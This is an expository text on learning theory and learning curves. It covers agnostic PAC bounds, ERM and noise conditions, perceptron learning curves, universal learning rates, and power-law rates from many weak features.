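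For a class of VC dimension $d$, take $d$ points that it shatters, make them equally likely, and label each by flipping its own biased coin. Some classifier in the class predicts the likelier label at every point, but the learner sees only about $n/d$ examples of each, so its excess error is about $0.17\sqrt{d/n}$. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, proved that no learner has a lower worst-case excess error on any class of dimension $d$ once $n/d$ is large, and that the constant 0.17 cannot be raised for all classes at once. The earlier textbook bound implied a constant of only 0.0009. With five examples and two points, the constant is already 0.168, so the limit is also a good approximation for small samples.

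### Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) returns the classifier in the class that makes the fewest training errors. That classifier's excess error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error across the class. For one fixed classifier, this gap is typically no more than $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The bound for the whole class is larger, about $\sqrt{(d/n)\log(n/d)}$, because it must allow for all the labellings that the Sauer–Shelah lemma permits.

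That calculation treats similar classifiers as if their gaps were unrelated. If two classifiers disagree on a share $s$ of inputs, the difference between their training errors fluctuates by only about $\sqrt{s/n}$. At this resolution the class contains at most about $(1/s)^d$ distinguishable classifiers, up to constants, so the largest fluctuation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s\,d\log(1/s)}{n}}.$$

Adding these up for $s=1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$ gives a total of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, because the terms shrink almost geometrically. This method is called chaining, and Ben-David and colleagues credit Michel Talagrand with using it to remove the logarithm in 1994.

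ERM therefore attains the agnostic rate without the voting needed when labels are error-free. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives a learner that matches the known lower bound for a wider family, in which classifiers may be undefined on some inputs.

### Why the same noise does not slow least squares

Suppose the learner in the coin example instead predicts the probability of a 1 and is scored by squared error. The observed frequency differs from the true probability by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and the excess loss is the square of that difference. The expected excess loss is at most $1/(4n)$ for every $g$. With 10,000 flips this bound is 0.000025, while the excess zero-one error can be 0.0017.

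Squared loss is curved at its minimum, so a small error in the estimate raises the loss only by the square of that error. Zero-one error stays constant until the estimate crosses one half, and then jumps by $2g$. Training with squared loss and converting the result to labels does not help with the hardest coins. The learner predicts the less likely side only if the observed frequency is off by at least $g$, and doing so raises the zero-one error by $2g$. This shows only that the excess zero-one error is at most twice the average error in the frequency, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

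One can make the comparison more general by looking at variances. Let a predictor have excess error $\varepsilon$, and let $v$ be the variance, on a single example, of the difference between its loss and that of the best predictor. Over $n$ examples the average difference has mean $\varepsilon$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{v/n}$. The data can rule the predictor out only if

$$\varepsilon \gtrsim \sqrt{v/n}.$$

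For a nearly fair coin, $v$ is close to 1 no matter how small $\varepsilon$ is, so the condition gives $1/\sqrt n$. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) shows that under squared loss, with outcomes between 0 and 1, $v$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ when the best predictor is the true conditional mean. Predictors close to the best one are then also easy to compare with it, and solving $\varepsilon=\sqrt{2\varepsilon/n}$ gives $\varepsilon=2/n$.

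### Labels that stay away from a coin toss

Classification has the same advantage if no label is close to a coin toss. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has label 1. The Massart condition requires that the class contain the best possible classifier and that

$$|\eta(x)-\tfrac12|\ge g\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

Wherever a classifier disagrees with the best one, it now pays at least $2g$. The variance $v$ is at most the probability of disagreement, and hence at most $\varepsilon/(2g)$, so the condition for ruling a classifier out gives an excess error of about $1/(2gn)$. Massart and Nédélec proved that, up to a logarithmic factor, the worst case for a class of dimension $d$ is of order

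$$\min\Big(\sqrt{\frac dn},\ \frac{d}{gn}\Big).$$

Suppose random noise flips a quarter of all labels. The lowest possible error is then 25%, but $g$ is 1/4, and the excess error still falls about as fast as with error-free labels. A misplaced threshold has lower training error than the correct one only if flipped labels outnumber correct ones among the examples between the two thresholds. This becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of those examples grows.

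A fixed flip rate makes the constant larger. The bound in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) implies that learning the correct half-space to a given accuracy takes about $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as much data when a share $r$ of labels is flipped. That factor is 4 at a flip rate of 25%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

Some proof methods fail to give the fast rate. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) points out that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds, which measure how far a learner departs from a prior distribution over classifiers, give only a $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate for thresholds with flipped labels. This is because the bounds depend on the training error, which never approaches zero. The paper's own bound gives a rate of $(\log n)/n$.

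The star number again determines whether the logarithm is needed. Hanneke proved that under the Massart condition the best possible guarantee is of order $1/n$ if this number is finite, as for thresholds, and $(\log n)/n$ if it is infinite, as for half-spaces in the plane. No learner can improve on these rates, so voting cannot remove the logarithm when labels are noisy. Massart and Nédélec had already shown that the logarithm is needed for half-spaces, with a lower bound that contains the factor $1-2g$. This factor is zero when labels are error-free, and in that case voting does remove the logarithm.

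### Labels that are sometimes close to a coin toss

Blurred images and ambiguous sentences may have labels that are almost pure chance. The Tsybakov condition allows such inputs but limits how common they are. The class must again contain the best possible classifier, and for some constant $C$ and some $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(|\eta(x)-\tfrac12|\le t\big)\le C\,t^{a/(1-a)}\quad\text{for all }t>0.$$

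Suppose a classifier disagrees with the best one on a share $m$ of inputs. It does the least damage if these are the noisiest inputs, but by the condition most of them must still lean by at least about $m^{(1-a)/a}$. The excess error is therefore at least about $m\cdot m^{(1-a)/a}=m^{1/a}$, so $m$ is at most about $\varepsilon^a$. Since $v\le m$, the data can rule the classifier out once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $\sqrt{\varepsilon^a/n}$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ and restoring the dimension gives

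$$\varepsilon\approx\Big(\frac dn\Big)^{1/(2-a)}.$$

| $a$ | Share of inputs within $t$ of a coin toss | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | $(d/n)^{1/2}$ |
| 1/3 | at most of order $\sqrt t$ | $(d/n)^{3/5}$ |
| 1/2 | at most of order $t$ | $(d/n)^{2/3}$ |
| 2/3 | at most of order $t^2$ | $(d/n)^{3/4}$ |
| 1 | none for small $t$ | $d/n$, sometimes with a logarithm |

As an example with $a=1/2$, let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the label be 1 with probability $x$. The best threshold is 1/2, and its error is 25%, the same as in the example with a quarter of labels flipped. Here, however, a fraction $2t$ of inputs have a label probability within $t$ of 1/2. A threshold misplaced by $t$ has an excess error of exactly $t^2$, while the difference in training error fluctuates by about $\sqrt{t/n}$. The two are equal at $t=n^{-1/3}$, which gives an excess error of order $n^{-2/3}$.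 For ERM the constant is about 0.26, so the excess error is roughly 0.0026 at 1,000 examples and 0.000026 at a million.

The expected zero-one error in this example is curved, growing as $t^2$, but the rate is still slower than $1/n$ because the training error jumps every time the threshold passes an example. Moving the threshold by $t$ changes the training error by a random amount of about $\sqrt{t/n}$. Under squared loss, moving a coefficient by $t$ changes the training loss by a random amount of only about $t/\sqrt n$, which is much smaller when $t$ is small.

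Least squares can exploit this by fitting a straight line to the 0–1 labels and putting the threshold where the line crosses one half. The excess zero-one error is then about $1/(6n)$, which is 16 times lower than with ERM at 1,000 examples and 158 times lower at a million. But the method relies on $\eta$ being a straight line. If it is not, the fitted line may cross one half in the wrong place, and more data will not correct this.

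The lower bound of order $(d/n)^{1/(2-a)}$ was already known, but the best upper bound for general classes, from Massart and Nédélec, was larger by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, removed that factor for every $a$ strictly between 0 and 1. Their learner looks for pairs of classifiers that both have few errors but often disagree. Labels in the region of disagreement must be close to coin tosses, so the learner separates that region from the rest. Repeating this about $\log\log(n/d)$ times gives a series of regions with increasing noise, and the learner returns a classifier that does nearly as well as ERM in each. The noisiest region has such low probability that even the agnostic rate is good enough there.

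This learner is proper, which is surprising because with error-free labels some classes have no optimal proper learner. By Hanneke's result, a logarithm is still necessary at $a=1$ for classes with infinite star number. So as $a$ approaches 1, either the constant in the new bound or the minimum sample size for which it holds must grow without limit.

### When the best classifier is outside the class

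Both noise conditions assume that the class contains the best possible classifier. If it doesn't, the coin problem can arise even when every label is correct. Suppose the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and the correct label is 1 for 51% of inputs. Choosing between the two classifiers is then the same as guessing which way a coin with $g=0.01$ is biased.

Memorizing labels helps if classifiers disagree on at most $K$ inputs. The factor of $K^{1/3}$ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues comes from a version of the coin argument with only one toss per coin. Suppose two classifiers disagree on $K$ inputs with total probability $q$, and one toss of a coin with lean $g$ permanently sets each input's label. Choosing the wrong classifier adds $2gq$ to the error, so an excess error of $\varepsilon$ requires $q$ to be about $\varepsilon/g$. A sample of $n$ examples contains about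 $nq$ of these inputs. If $nq$ is below about $1/g^2$, the sample does not reveal which way the coins lean. If $nq$ is below about $gK$, memorizing does not make up for a wrong choice. The largest sample within both limits occurs when $g=K^{-1/3}$, and the learner then needs about $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ examples.

*Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) shows that rates faster than $1/\sqrt n$ are possible under suitable noise conditions even if the best classifier lies outside the class. Empirical risk minimization may be suboptimal in that case, and the paper's learner returns functions outside the class.

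### When the best classifier makes few errors

Let $L^*$ be the error of the best classifier in the class. A classifier with error $L^*+\varepsilon$ can disagree with it on at most a share $2L^*+\varepsilon$ of inputs, because at least one of the two is wrong wherever they disagree. Using this share as $v$ gives an excess error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*d}{n}}+\frac dn .$$

The formula needs no assumption about where the noise is. At $L^*=0$ it gives the realizable rate, and for any fixed positive $L^*$ it eventually gives the root rate. The two terms are equal at $n=d/L^*$, which is 1,000 examples when $d=10$ and the best error is 1%. In the worst case, the curve's exponent therefore starts near one and falls towards one half as $n$ grows, so a small experiment with slightly noisy labels could suggest a faster rate than a larger one would.

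ERM comes close to this formula. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) proved in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* that for some classes every proper learner, including ERM, has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/L^*)}$ in the first term. At a best error of 1%, this factor is only about 2.1, up to constants. They also gave the first learner that provably beats ERM in the agnostic setting. It too uses pairs of good classifiers that disagree. Exactly one of the two is wrong at each input where they differ, so these inputs account for a large share of the errors and the remaining inputs are easier. The learner trains one classifier for the inputs where the pair disagrees and another for the rest, but its guarantee has a factor of $\ln^5(n/d)$ in the second term.

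Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed that factor too. Their learner is deterministic and does not need to know $L^*$, and it attains the formula at every value of $L^*$, up to a constant. It extends the one-inclusion graph. Noisy labels may match none of the labellings that the class can produce, so the new graph contains every possible labelling of the $n$ points. If the best classifier makes $k$ errors on a labelling, at most

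$$k+120\sqrt{dk}+7202\,d$$

arrows leave that vertex, and each is again one mistake on a hidden label.

The coefficient of 1 on $k$ is essential. An earlier construction by Long had a coefficient of 15, so a best error of 1% would give a guarantee of 15% however much data there was. For the same reason, Mathiasen and colleagues could not finish with a plain majority vote, which can double the total error. Doubling is harmless when the best error is zero, but otherwise it also doubles the part of the error that more data cannot remove. They instead average the predictions of rules trained on growing portions of the data, and use separate examples to choose the cut-off above which the average counts as a 1. The final bound multiplies the formula by $2\times10^8$, so with a best error of 25% it guarantees nothing until there are more than $10^{16}$ examples per unit of $d$.

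## One fixed problem compared with the worst case

The worst-case lower bound of about $d/(2en)$ for error-free labels uses a different distribution for each sample size. In an experiment the data source stays the same, and its learning curve can fall much faster than the worst-case rate.

Two candidate classifiers are enough to show the difference. Suppose they disagree on a share $q$ of inputs and either may be correct. One example from that region identifies the correct classifier, and without such an example the learner can only guess. Averaged over the two possibilities, its error is

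$$\frac q2\,(1-q)^n .$$

| Share $q$ on which the two disagree | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0174 | 0.0000013 | below $10^{-46}$ |
| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0018 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.001 | 0.00050 | 0.00045 | 0.00018 |
| Worst $q$ for each sample size | 0.0175 | 0.0018 | 0.00018 |

Every fixed $q$ gives an exponential curve. The last row falls as $1/(2en)$, but no single problem has that curve. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes the worst-case rate as the upper envelope of all the individual learning curves. Measuring it would mean repeating an experiment with many data sources and keeping only the worst result at each sample size.

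An exponential curve can still fall slowly over the measured range. With $q=0.001$, the error falls by less than a tenth between 10 and 100 examples.

### A perceptron with real-valued weights

Physicists worked out many learning curves for fixed problems around 1990, mostly for the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each of its $N$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In the standard setup, a "teacher" perceptron with unknown weights labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron learns from the labeled examples. If the inputs have no preferred direction, the student's error is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by 180 degrees, so a student whose weight vector is 18 degrees from the teacher's mislabels 10% of inputs.

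A rough calculation gives the exponent. The share of weight vectors with an error near $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^N$ as $\varepsilon$ gets small. A student with error $\varepsilon$ fits all $n$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, or about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. The product $\varepsilon^N e^{-n\varepsilon}$ is largest at $\varepsilon=N/n$, so most students that still fit the data should have roughly this error.

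This "annealed approximation" gives the wrong constant. With two weights, the only unknown is an angle, and the problem is nearly the same as finding a threshold on a line. Viering and Loog report an exact curve of $2/(3n)$ for this case, whereas the approximation gives $1/n$. For large $N$, physicists used the more refined replica method, which describes the limit where $n$ and $N$ grow together at a fixed ratio. With many examples per weight, the results are as follows.

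| Student | Error |
|---|---|
| Gibbs learning (a random perceptron that fits the data) | $0.625\,N/n$ |
| Maximum margin (the perceptron whose boundary is farthest from the examples) | $0.50\,N/n$ |
| Bayes-optimal (a vote of all perceptrons that fit the data) | $0.442\,N/n$ |

Géza Györgyi and Naftali Tishby published the Gibbs result in 1990, and Manfred Opper and David Haussler published the Bayes-optimal result in 1991. At 100 examples per weight, the Gibbs error is about 0.63% and the Bayes-optimal error is about 0.44%.

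The ratio between them is $\sqrt2$, for a geometric reason. If the teacher's weights were drawn at random, then to someone who has seen only the data, the teacher is another random perceptron that fits. The angle between two random students is therefore the same as the angle between a student and the teacher. Let $c$ be the cosine of this angle, with all weight vectors scaled to length 1. The average of all the students that fit has length $\sqrt c$, and its dot product with the teacher is $c$, so the cosine of the angle between the average and the teacher is $c/\sqrt c=\sqrt c$. For small angles, taking the square root of the cosine divides the angle by $\sqrt2$. When $N$ is large, the vote of all the students gives almost the same answers as this average student.

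These perceptrons have VC dimension $N$. Both constants lie between those of the simple worst-case lower bound (0.18) and the one-inclusion guarantee (1), so the worst-case theory predicts the curve for this ordinary problem to within a small factor.

### Weights of plus or minus one

The curve looks completely different if every weight must be either $+1$ or $-1$. A student that differs from the teacher in $j$ weights has error

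$$\varepsilon_j=\frac1\pi\arccos\Big(1-\frac{2j}{N}\Big),$$

and there are $\binom Nj$ such students. With 1,000 weights, even a single wrong weight causes an error of 2%. There are no students with smaller errors except the teacher itself, whereas real-valued weights allow students arbitrarily close to the teacher.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, turned this observation into a proof. The expected number of students at distance $j$ that fit all the data is

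$$\binom Nj(1-\varepsilon_j)^n .$$

The binomial coefficient grows exponentially with $N$ and the other factor shrinks exponentially with $n$, so whether their product grows or shrinks depends on the ratio $n/N$. Above 1.448 examples per weight, the product shrinks toward zero at every distance. With probability approaching one as $N$ grows, only the teacher fits the data, so any learner that fits the data has zero error. The last students to be eliminated have an error of about 25%, so the bound on the error drops directly from about 25% to zero.

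The bound of 1.448 goes back to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida. According to replica calculations, the true transition for Gibbs learning comes a little earlier, at 1.245 examples per weight. Györgyi published an analysis of this transition in 1990, as did Haim Sompolinsky, Tishby and Sebastian Seung. The replica method had no rigorous justification when Haussler and colleagues wrote, but they note that 1.245 agrees with exhaustive computer searches for up to 32 weights. The transition cannot occur below one example per weight, because distinguishing among $2^N$ teachers takes at least $N$ yes-or-no labels.

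The usual VC bound of order $N/n$ guarantees zero error only once it falls below the smallest possible nonzero error, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$. That takes on the order of $N^{3/2}$ examples, or about 30,000 for 1,000 weights, although around 1,450 are enough. The VC bound treats every wrong student as if its error were just above the target level, but most have much larger errors.

The drop is perfectly abrupt only in the limit of large $N$, and it does not survive much noise. Haussler and colleagues added random noise to the inputs before the teacher labelled them. If the best achievable error is below about 2%, their bound still jumps, but to a nonzero excess error. Beyond the jump, with $\alpha=n/N$, the excess error falls at least as fast as

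$$\Big(\frac{\log\alpha}{\alpha}\Big)^2,$$

an exponent of nearly two. A student with excess error $\Delta$ disagrees with the best one on a share of inputs of order $\sqrt\Delta$, which corresponds to the Tsybakov condition with $a=1/2$. That condition alone would give an exponent of only 2/3. The curve is steeper here because so few students are nearly as good as the best one.

Even for one class and one input distribution, the curve can depend on which classifier is correct. Haussler and colleagues consider rules of the form "label 1 if all of these variables are 1", with $N$ random binary variables. If the correct label is always 1, each example rules out the variables that are 0 in it, about half of those that remain. After roughly $\log_2N$ examples, or about 10 for 1,000 variables, none are left and the error is zero. If the correct label is always 0, the error has no such sudden drop,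 and their bound on it falls only as a power law with a logarithmic factor.

### Experiments with binary and real-valued inputs

Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, looked for such differences in neural networks trained on four artificial tasks with error-free labels. In "majority", the correct output is 1 if more than half of 50 binary inputs are 1. In "threshold", the inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 if their sum exceeds 25. The other two tasks have 26 inputs, and the correct output indicates whether the last input disagrees with the majority or threshold result of the other 25.

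For the simpler tasks, they trained 20 networks without hidden units at each of many sample sizes from 40 to 500. For the harder ones, they trained 40 networks with three hidden units at each size, up to 1,000 examples. They tested every network on 2,048 new examples and discarded runs that failed to fit the training data. They then transformed an exponential curve and a curve of the form $B/(n+a)$ into straight lines and compared their fit using the squared correlation $r^2$.

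| Task | Inputs | $r^2$, exponential | $r^2$, $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | binary | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Threshold | real-valued | 0.943 | 0.996 |
| Majority with extra input | binary | 0.994 | 0.940 |
| Threshold with extra input | real-valued, except the last | 0.959 | 0.997 |

An exponential fits the binary tasks better, and $1/n$ fits the real-valued ones better, with a constant close to the one in the worst-case bound. This is decent evidence that the type of input matters, but weaker evidence for the exact formulas, because the sample sizes span little more than a factor of ten and Cohn and Tesauro did not try other exponents. They generated artificial data from each fitted curve to see whether the measured $r^2$ was plausible. For majority with the extra input, this check did not favour the exponential, and part of the measured curve seemed to fall more slowly than an exponential.

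The reason for the exponential curves is also unclear. Theories from the same period predicted them if there was a gap between the error of a perfect network and that of the next best one, as there is for perceptrons with weights of $\pm1$. But Cohn and Tesauro's networks had real-valued weights, and *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992) reported no evidence of such a gap. With 50 binary inputs there are finitely many classifiers, which guarantees an exponential curve eventually. However, a classifier may be wrong on just one of the $2^{50}$ inputs, so this guarantee doesn't explain exponential curves at samples of 500. Cohn and Tesauro had suggested earlier that training might for some reason avoid nearly perfect solutions, which would produce a gap in practice.

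### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Suppose $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the label is 1 with probability $x$, as in the earlier example where ERM had an excess error of order $n^{-2/3}$. Viering and Loog report the exact error of the nearest-neighbour rule, which a researcher named Peterson derived:

$$\frac13+\frac{3n+5}{2(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)} .$$

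For large $n$ the second term is about $3/(2n^2)$. It is 0.010 at ten examples and 0.00014 at a hundred.

The exponent of two comes from the ends of the interval. If the neighbour is at $x'$, the two labels differ with probability

$$2x(1-x)+(x'-x)(1-2x).$$

The first term averages 1/3. In the second term, the differences cancel because the neighbour is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The exception is inputs within about $1/n$ of an end, where the neighbour tends to lie further inside. These inputs are a share of order $1/n$ of the total, and their shift is also of order $1/n$, so the total effect is of order $1/n^2$.

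The rule converges quickly, but to a poor limit. The best classifier has an error of 1/4, so the rule's excess error never falls below 1/12.

The same rule can also have an exponential curve. If two equally common classes are far enough apart, it misclassifies a point only when all $n$ training examples belong to the other class, so its error is $2^{-n}$, or about one in a million with 20 examples. Viering and Loog trace this example to Thomas Cover and Peter Hart, and call it the first provably exponential learning curve.

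### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues studied how fast a single learner's error can fall on each fixed problem when labels are error-free. They call a class learnable at rate $R(n)$ if some learner has an expected error of at most $C\,R(cn)$ for every realizable distribution, where the constants $C$ and $c$ may depend on the distribution. VC theory requires the same constants for all distributions. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, the best possible rate for any class with at least three classifiers is either exponential, $1/n$ or arbitrarily slow.

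A game between a learner and an adversary determines which of the three applies. In each round, the adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary declares the prediction wrong. At least one classifier in the class must always agree with all the labels so far. If the adversary has a plan for continuing forever whatever the learner predicts, the class has an infinite Littlestone tree. The tree's nodes are the inputs in the plan, and each node has one branch for each label.

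Classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have an exponential rate. One example is the class of thresholds on the natural numbers, which label 1 every number from some $t$ upwards. Once the adversary has labelled some number 1, only finitely many thresholds remain, so the game must end. A learner can predict 0 everywhere until it sees a 1, then put the threshold at the smallest number labelled 1. Let $p$ be the probability of drawing the smallest number that has positive probability and correct label 1. Once that number is in the sample, the learner makes no more mistakes, so its expected error is at most $(1-p)^n$. The worst-case rate for this class is still $1/n$, because $p$ can be as small as $1/n$.

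**One over $n$.** For thresholds on the real line, the adversary can always name a point in the middle of the remaining interval, so the game never ends. When this happens, the best rate is $1/n$, provided the adversary cannot also keep a harder game going forever. In round $k$ of the harder game, the adversary names $k$ inputs, the learner chooses any of their $2^k$ labellings, and some classifier in the class must still agree with every label so far. A plan for playing this game forever is called an infinite VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone). No class of finite VC dimension $d$ has one, because in round $d+1$ the adversary would need $d+1$ inputs that allow every labelling, and the class has no such inputs.

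The class of all classifiers on the natural numbers can only be learned at **arbitrarily slow** rates, because it has an infinite VCL tree: the adversary can keep naming new numbers. A learner can still drive its error to zero on every problem, but the labels it has seen give no information about the labels of other numbers. For any learner and any rate, there is a fixed distribution on which the learner's error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

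The proof turns winning strategies for these games into learners. If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, some strategy makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence of examples, but the last mistake may come late. Bousquet and colleagues therefore run it on several batches of data and combine the results. For the $1/n$ rate, the learner eventually finds a number $k$ and a way to rule out one labelling of any $k$ inputs. From then on the class behaves like one of VC dimension $k-1$, so predicting with the one-inclusion graph achieves that rate.

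VC dimension alone does not determine the rate. Divide a set of inputs into separate blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let each classifier assign 1 to some of the inputs in a single block and 0 to all other inputs. The VC dimension is infinite, so no worst-case guarantee exists. But once a 1 appears in the data, the block is known and only finitely many classifiers remain, so the error falls exponentially on every fixed problem. Half-spaces are a more natural example. Their rate is $1/n$ on real-valued inputs, but it is exponential when the inputs are non-negative whole numbers and the coefficients are positive.

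Fixing the distribution does not always help much. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by András Antos and Gábor Lugosi that for every $d$ there is a class of VC dimension $d$ on which every learner has an error of at least $cd/n$ for some fixed distribution. The constant $c$ can be as close to 1/2 as one likes. Like the other lower bounds of this kind, this one holds for infinitely many sample sizes but perhaps not all, so the error could be lower at the sizes in between.

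### Empirical risk minimization and noisy labels

The learners in these proofs are unusual, and empirical risk minimization (ERM), which simply fits the data, can be much slower. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found four possible rates for ERM with error-free labels: exponential, $1/n$, $(\log n)/n$ and arbitrarily slow. These are guarantees for every way of choosing among the classifiers that fit.

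Thresholds on the natural numbers again show the difference. Suppose the correct label is 0 for every number that occurs. This problem is realizable, because a threshold placed far enough out has arbitrarily small error. ERM must return some threshold and may place it just above the largest number in the sample. It then errs when a new number is larger than all the previous ones. This happens with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, and close to that if the probability of large numbers falls slowly. The learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 makes no mistakes on this problem.

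With noisy labels, a finite class still has an exponential rate. Suppose the best of 1,000 classifiers has an error at least 0.05 lower than any other. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that ERM picks a wrong one is at most $1{,}000\,e^{-0.00125n}$. This bound exceeds 1 below about 5,500 examples, but is around $10^{-8}$ at 20,000. The worst-case rate for the same class is $1/\sqrt n$, because the worst case allows a different problem at each sample size, and the gap between the best two classifiers can be smaller when $n$ is larger.

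Hanneke and Moran (2026) showed in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that the same two trees determine the best rate for infinite classes. If a class has no infinite Littlestone tree, the best rate is slightly slower than exponential. A learner can achieve any rate whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, such as $e^{-n/\log n}$, but not $e^{-cn}$ on every problem. If the class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the best rate is $o(n^{-1/2})$, meaning that the excess error multiplied by $\sqrt n$ goes to zero on each fixed problem. Hanneke and Xu (2025) proved in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* that ERM has this $o(n^{-1/2})$ rate for every infinite class of finite VC dimension.

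| Class | Best learner, error-free labels | ERM, error-free labels | Best learner, noisy labels | ERM, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three classifiers | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ |
| Thresholds on natural numbers | $e^{-n}$ | $1/n$ | $e^{-o(n)}$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
| Exactly one natural number labelled 1 | $e^{-n}$ | $(\log n)/n$ | $e^{-o(n)}$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
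| Thresholds on the real line | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
| Half-planes | $1/n$ | $(\log n)/n$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |
| Any labelling within one finite block | $e^{-n}$ | arbitrarily slow | $e^{-o(n)}$ | arbitrarily slow |

The rate $o(n^{-1/2})$ covers many exponents. For thresholds under the Tsybakov condition, ERM's exponent is $1/(2-a)$, which is above one half for every positive $a$ but gets arbitrarily close to one half when the labels near the boundary are noisy enough.

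## Problems with many weak features or rare items

On some fixed problems the error falls more slowly than $1/n$ at every sample size, because there is always more to learn. A response may depend on infinitely many features, each weaker than the last, or a text may draw on infinitely many words, each rarer than the last. The error can then fall arbitrarily slowly, as it can for the class of all classifiers on the natural numbers. But if the feature strengths or word frequencies follow a power law, the learning curve does too, and a short calculation gives its exponent.

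### How many features to fit

Suppose a response is the sum of noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and the effects of independent features, listed from strongest to weakest. Feature $j$ contributes a variance of $s\,j^{-(1+s)}$, so a model that keeps only the first $k$ features leaves about $k^{-s}$ unexplained. Each fitted coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the error, so the excess error is roughly

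$$\frac{\sigma^2k}{n}+k^{-s}.$$

Adding features raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $\sigma^2/n=s\,k^{-(1+s)}$, so the best number of features is

$$k(n)=\Big(\frac{sn}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{1/(1+s)}.$$

At this value the unexplained part equals $\sigma^2k(n)/(sn)$, and the total is

$$\Big(1+\frac1s\Big)\frac{\sigma^2k(n)}{n}\;\propto\;n^{-s/(1+s)}.$$

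The number $k(n)$ is the effective dimension of the problem at sample size $n$. The formula has the same form as $\sigma^2p/n$ in ordinary regression, but $k(n)$ grows with $n$, so $k(n)/n$ falls more slowly than $1/n$.

With $s=1/2$, halving the unexplained part takes four times as many features. The effective dimension grows as $n^{2/3}$ and the exponent is $1/3$. With $s=4$, doubling the number of features cuts the unexplained part to a sixteenth, so a few features suffice over a wide range of sample sizes and the exponent is $4/5$. The exponent approaches one as $s$ grows. The table takes $\sigma^2=1$.

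| Left unexplained by $k$ features | Best $k$ at 1,000 examples | Best $k$ at 1,000,000 | Excess error at 1,000 | Excess error at 1,000,000 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k^{-1/2}$ | 63 | 6,300 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 1/3 |
| $k^{-1}$ | 32 | 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.0020 | 1/2 |
| $k^{-4}$ | 5 | 21 | 0.0066 | 0.000026 | 4/5 |
| $e^{-k}$ | 7 | 14 | 0.0079 | 0.000015 | 1, with a logarithm |
| nothing beyond 10 features | 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.000010 | 1 |

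These figures are slightly too low because omitted features act as extra noise. For independent Gaussian features, the first excess-error entry should be about 0.20 instead of 0.19. The correction disappears as $k(n)/n$ shrinks.

Smooth functions are a standard source of such problems. A function of $q$ variables can be written as a sum of waves, about $\omega^q$ of which have frequencies up to $\omega$. If the function has $r$ derivatives, the waves above $\omega$ contribute a variance of about $\omega^{-2r}$. Keeping $k=\omega^q$ waves leaves a variance of about $k^{-2r/q}$, so $s=2r/q$ and the exponent is $2r/(2r+q)$. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* gives this as the best worst-case rate for such functions. A twice-differentiable function has $s=4$ with one variable and $s=1/2$ with eight. With 100 variables, the exponent is only 0.04.

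### Faster curves without noise

When $\sigma^2=0$, the only noise comes from the features that the model leaves out. Its variance is $k^{-s}$, and it adds about $k^{-s}\,k/(n-k)$ to the error, for a total of

$$k^{-s}\,\frac{n}{n-k}.$$

This is smallest at $k=sn/(1+s)$, a fixed share of the sample size, so the error falls as $n^{-s}$. The exponent rises from $1/3$ to $1/2$ for $s=1/2$, and from $4/5$ to 4 for $s=4$.

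The difference comes from how many examples the learner uses per fitted feature. With $s=4$ and a million examples, it uses about 48,000 per feature in the noisy problem, almost all of them to average out the noise, and 1.25 per feature in the noise-free problem.

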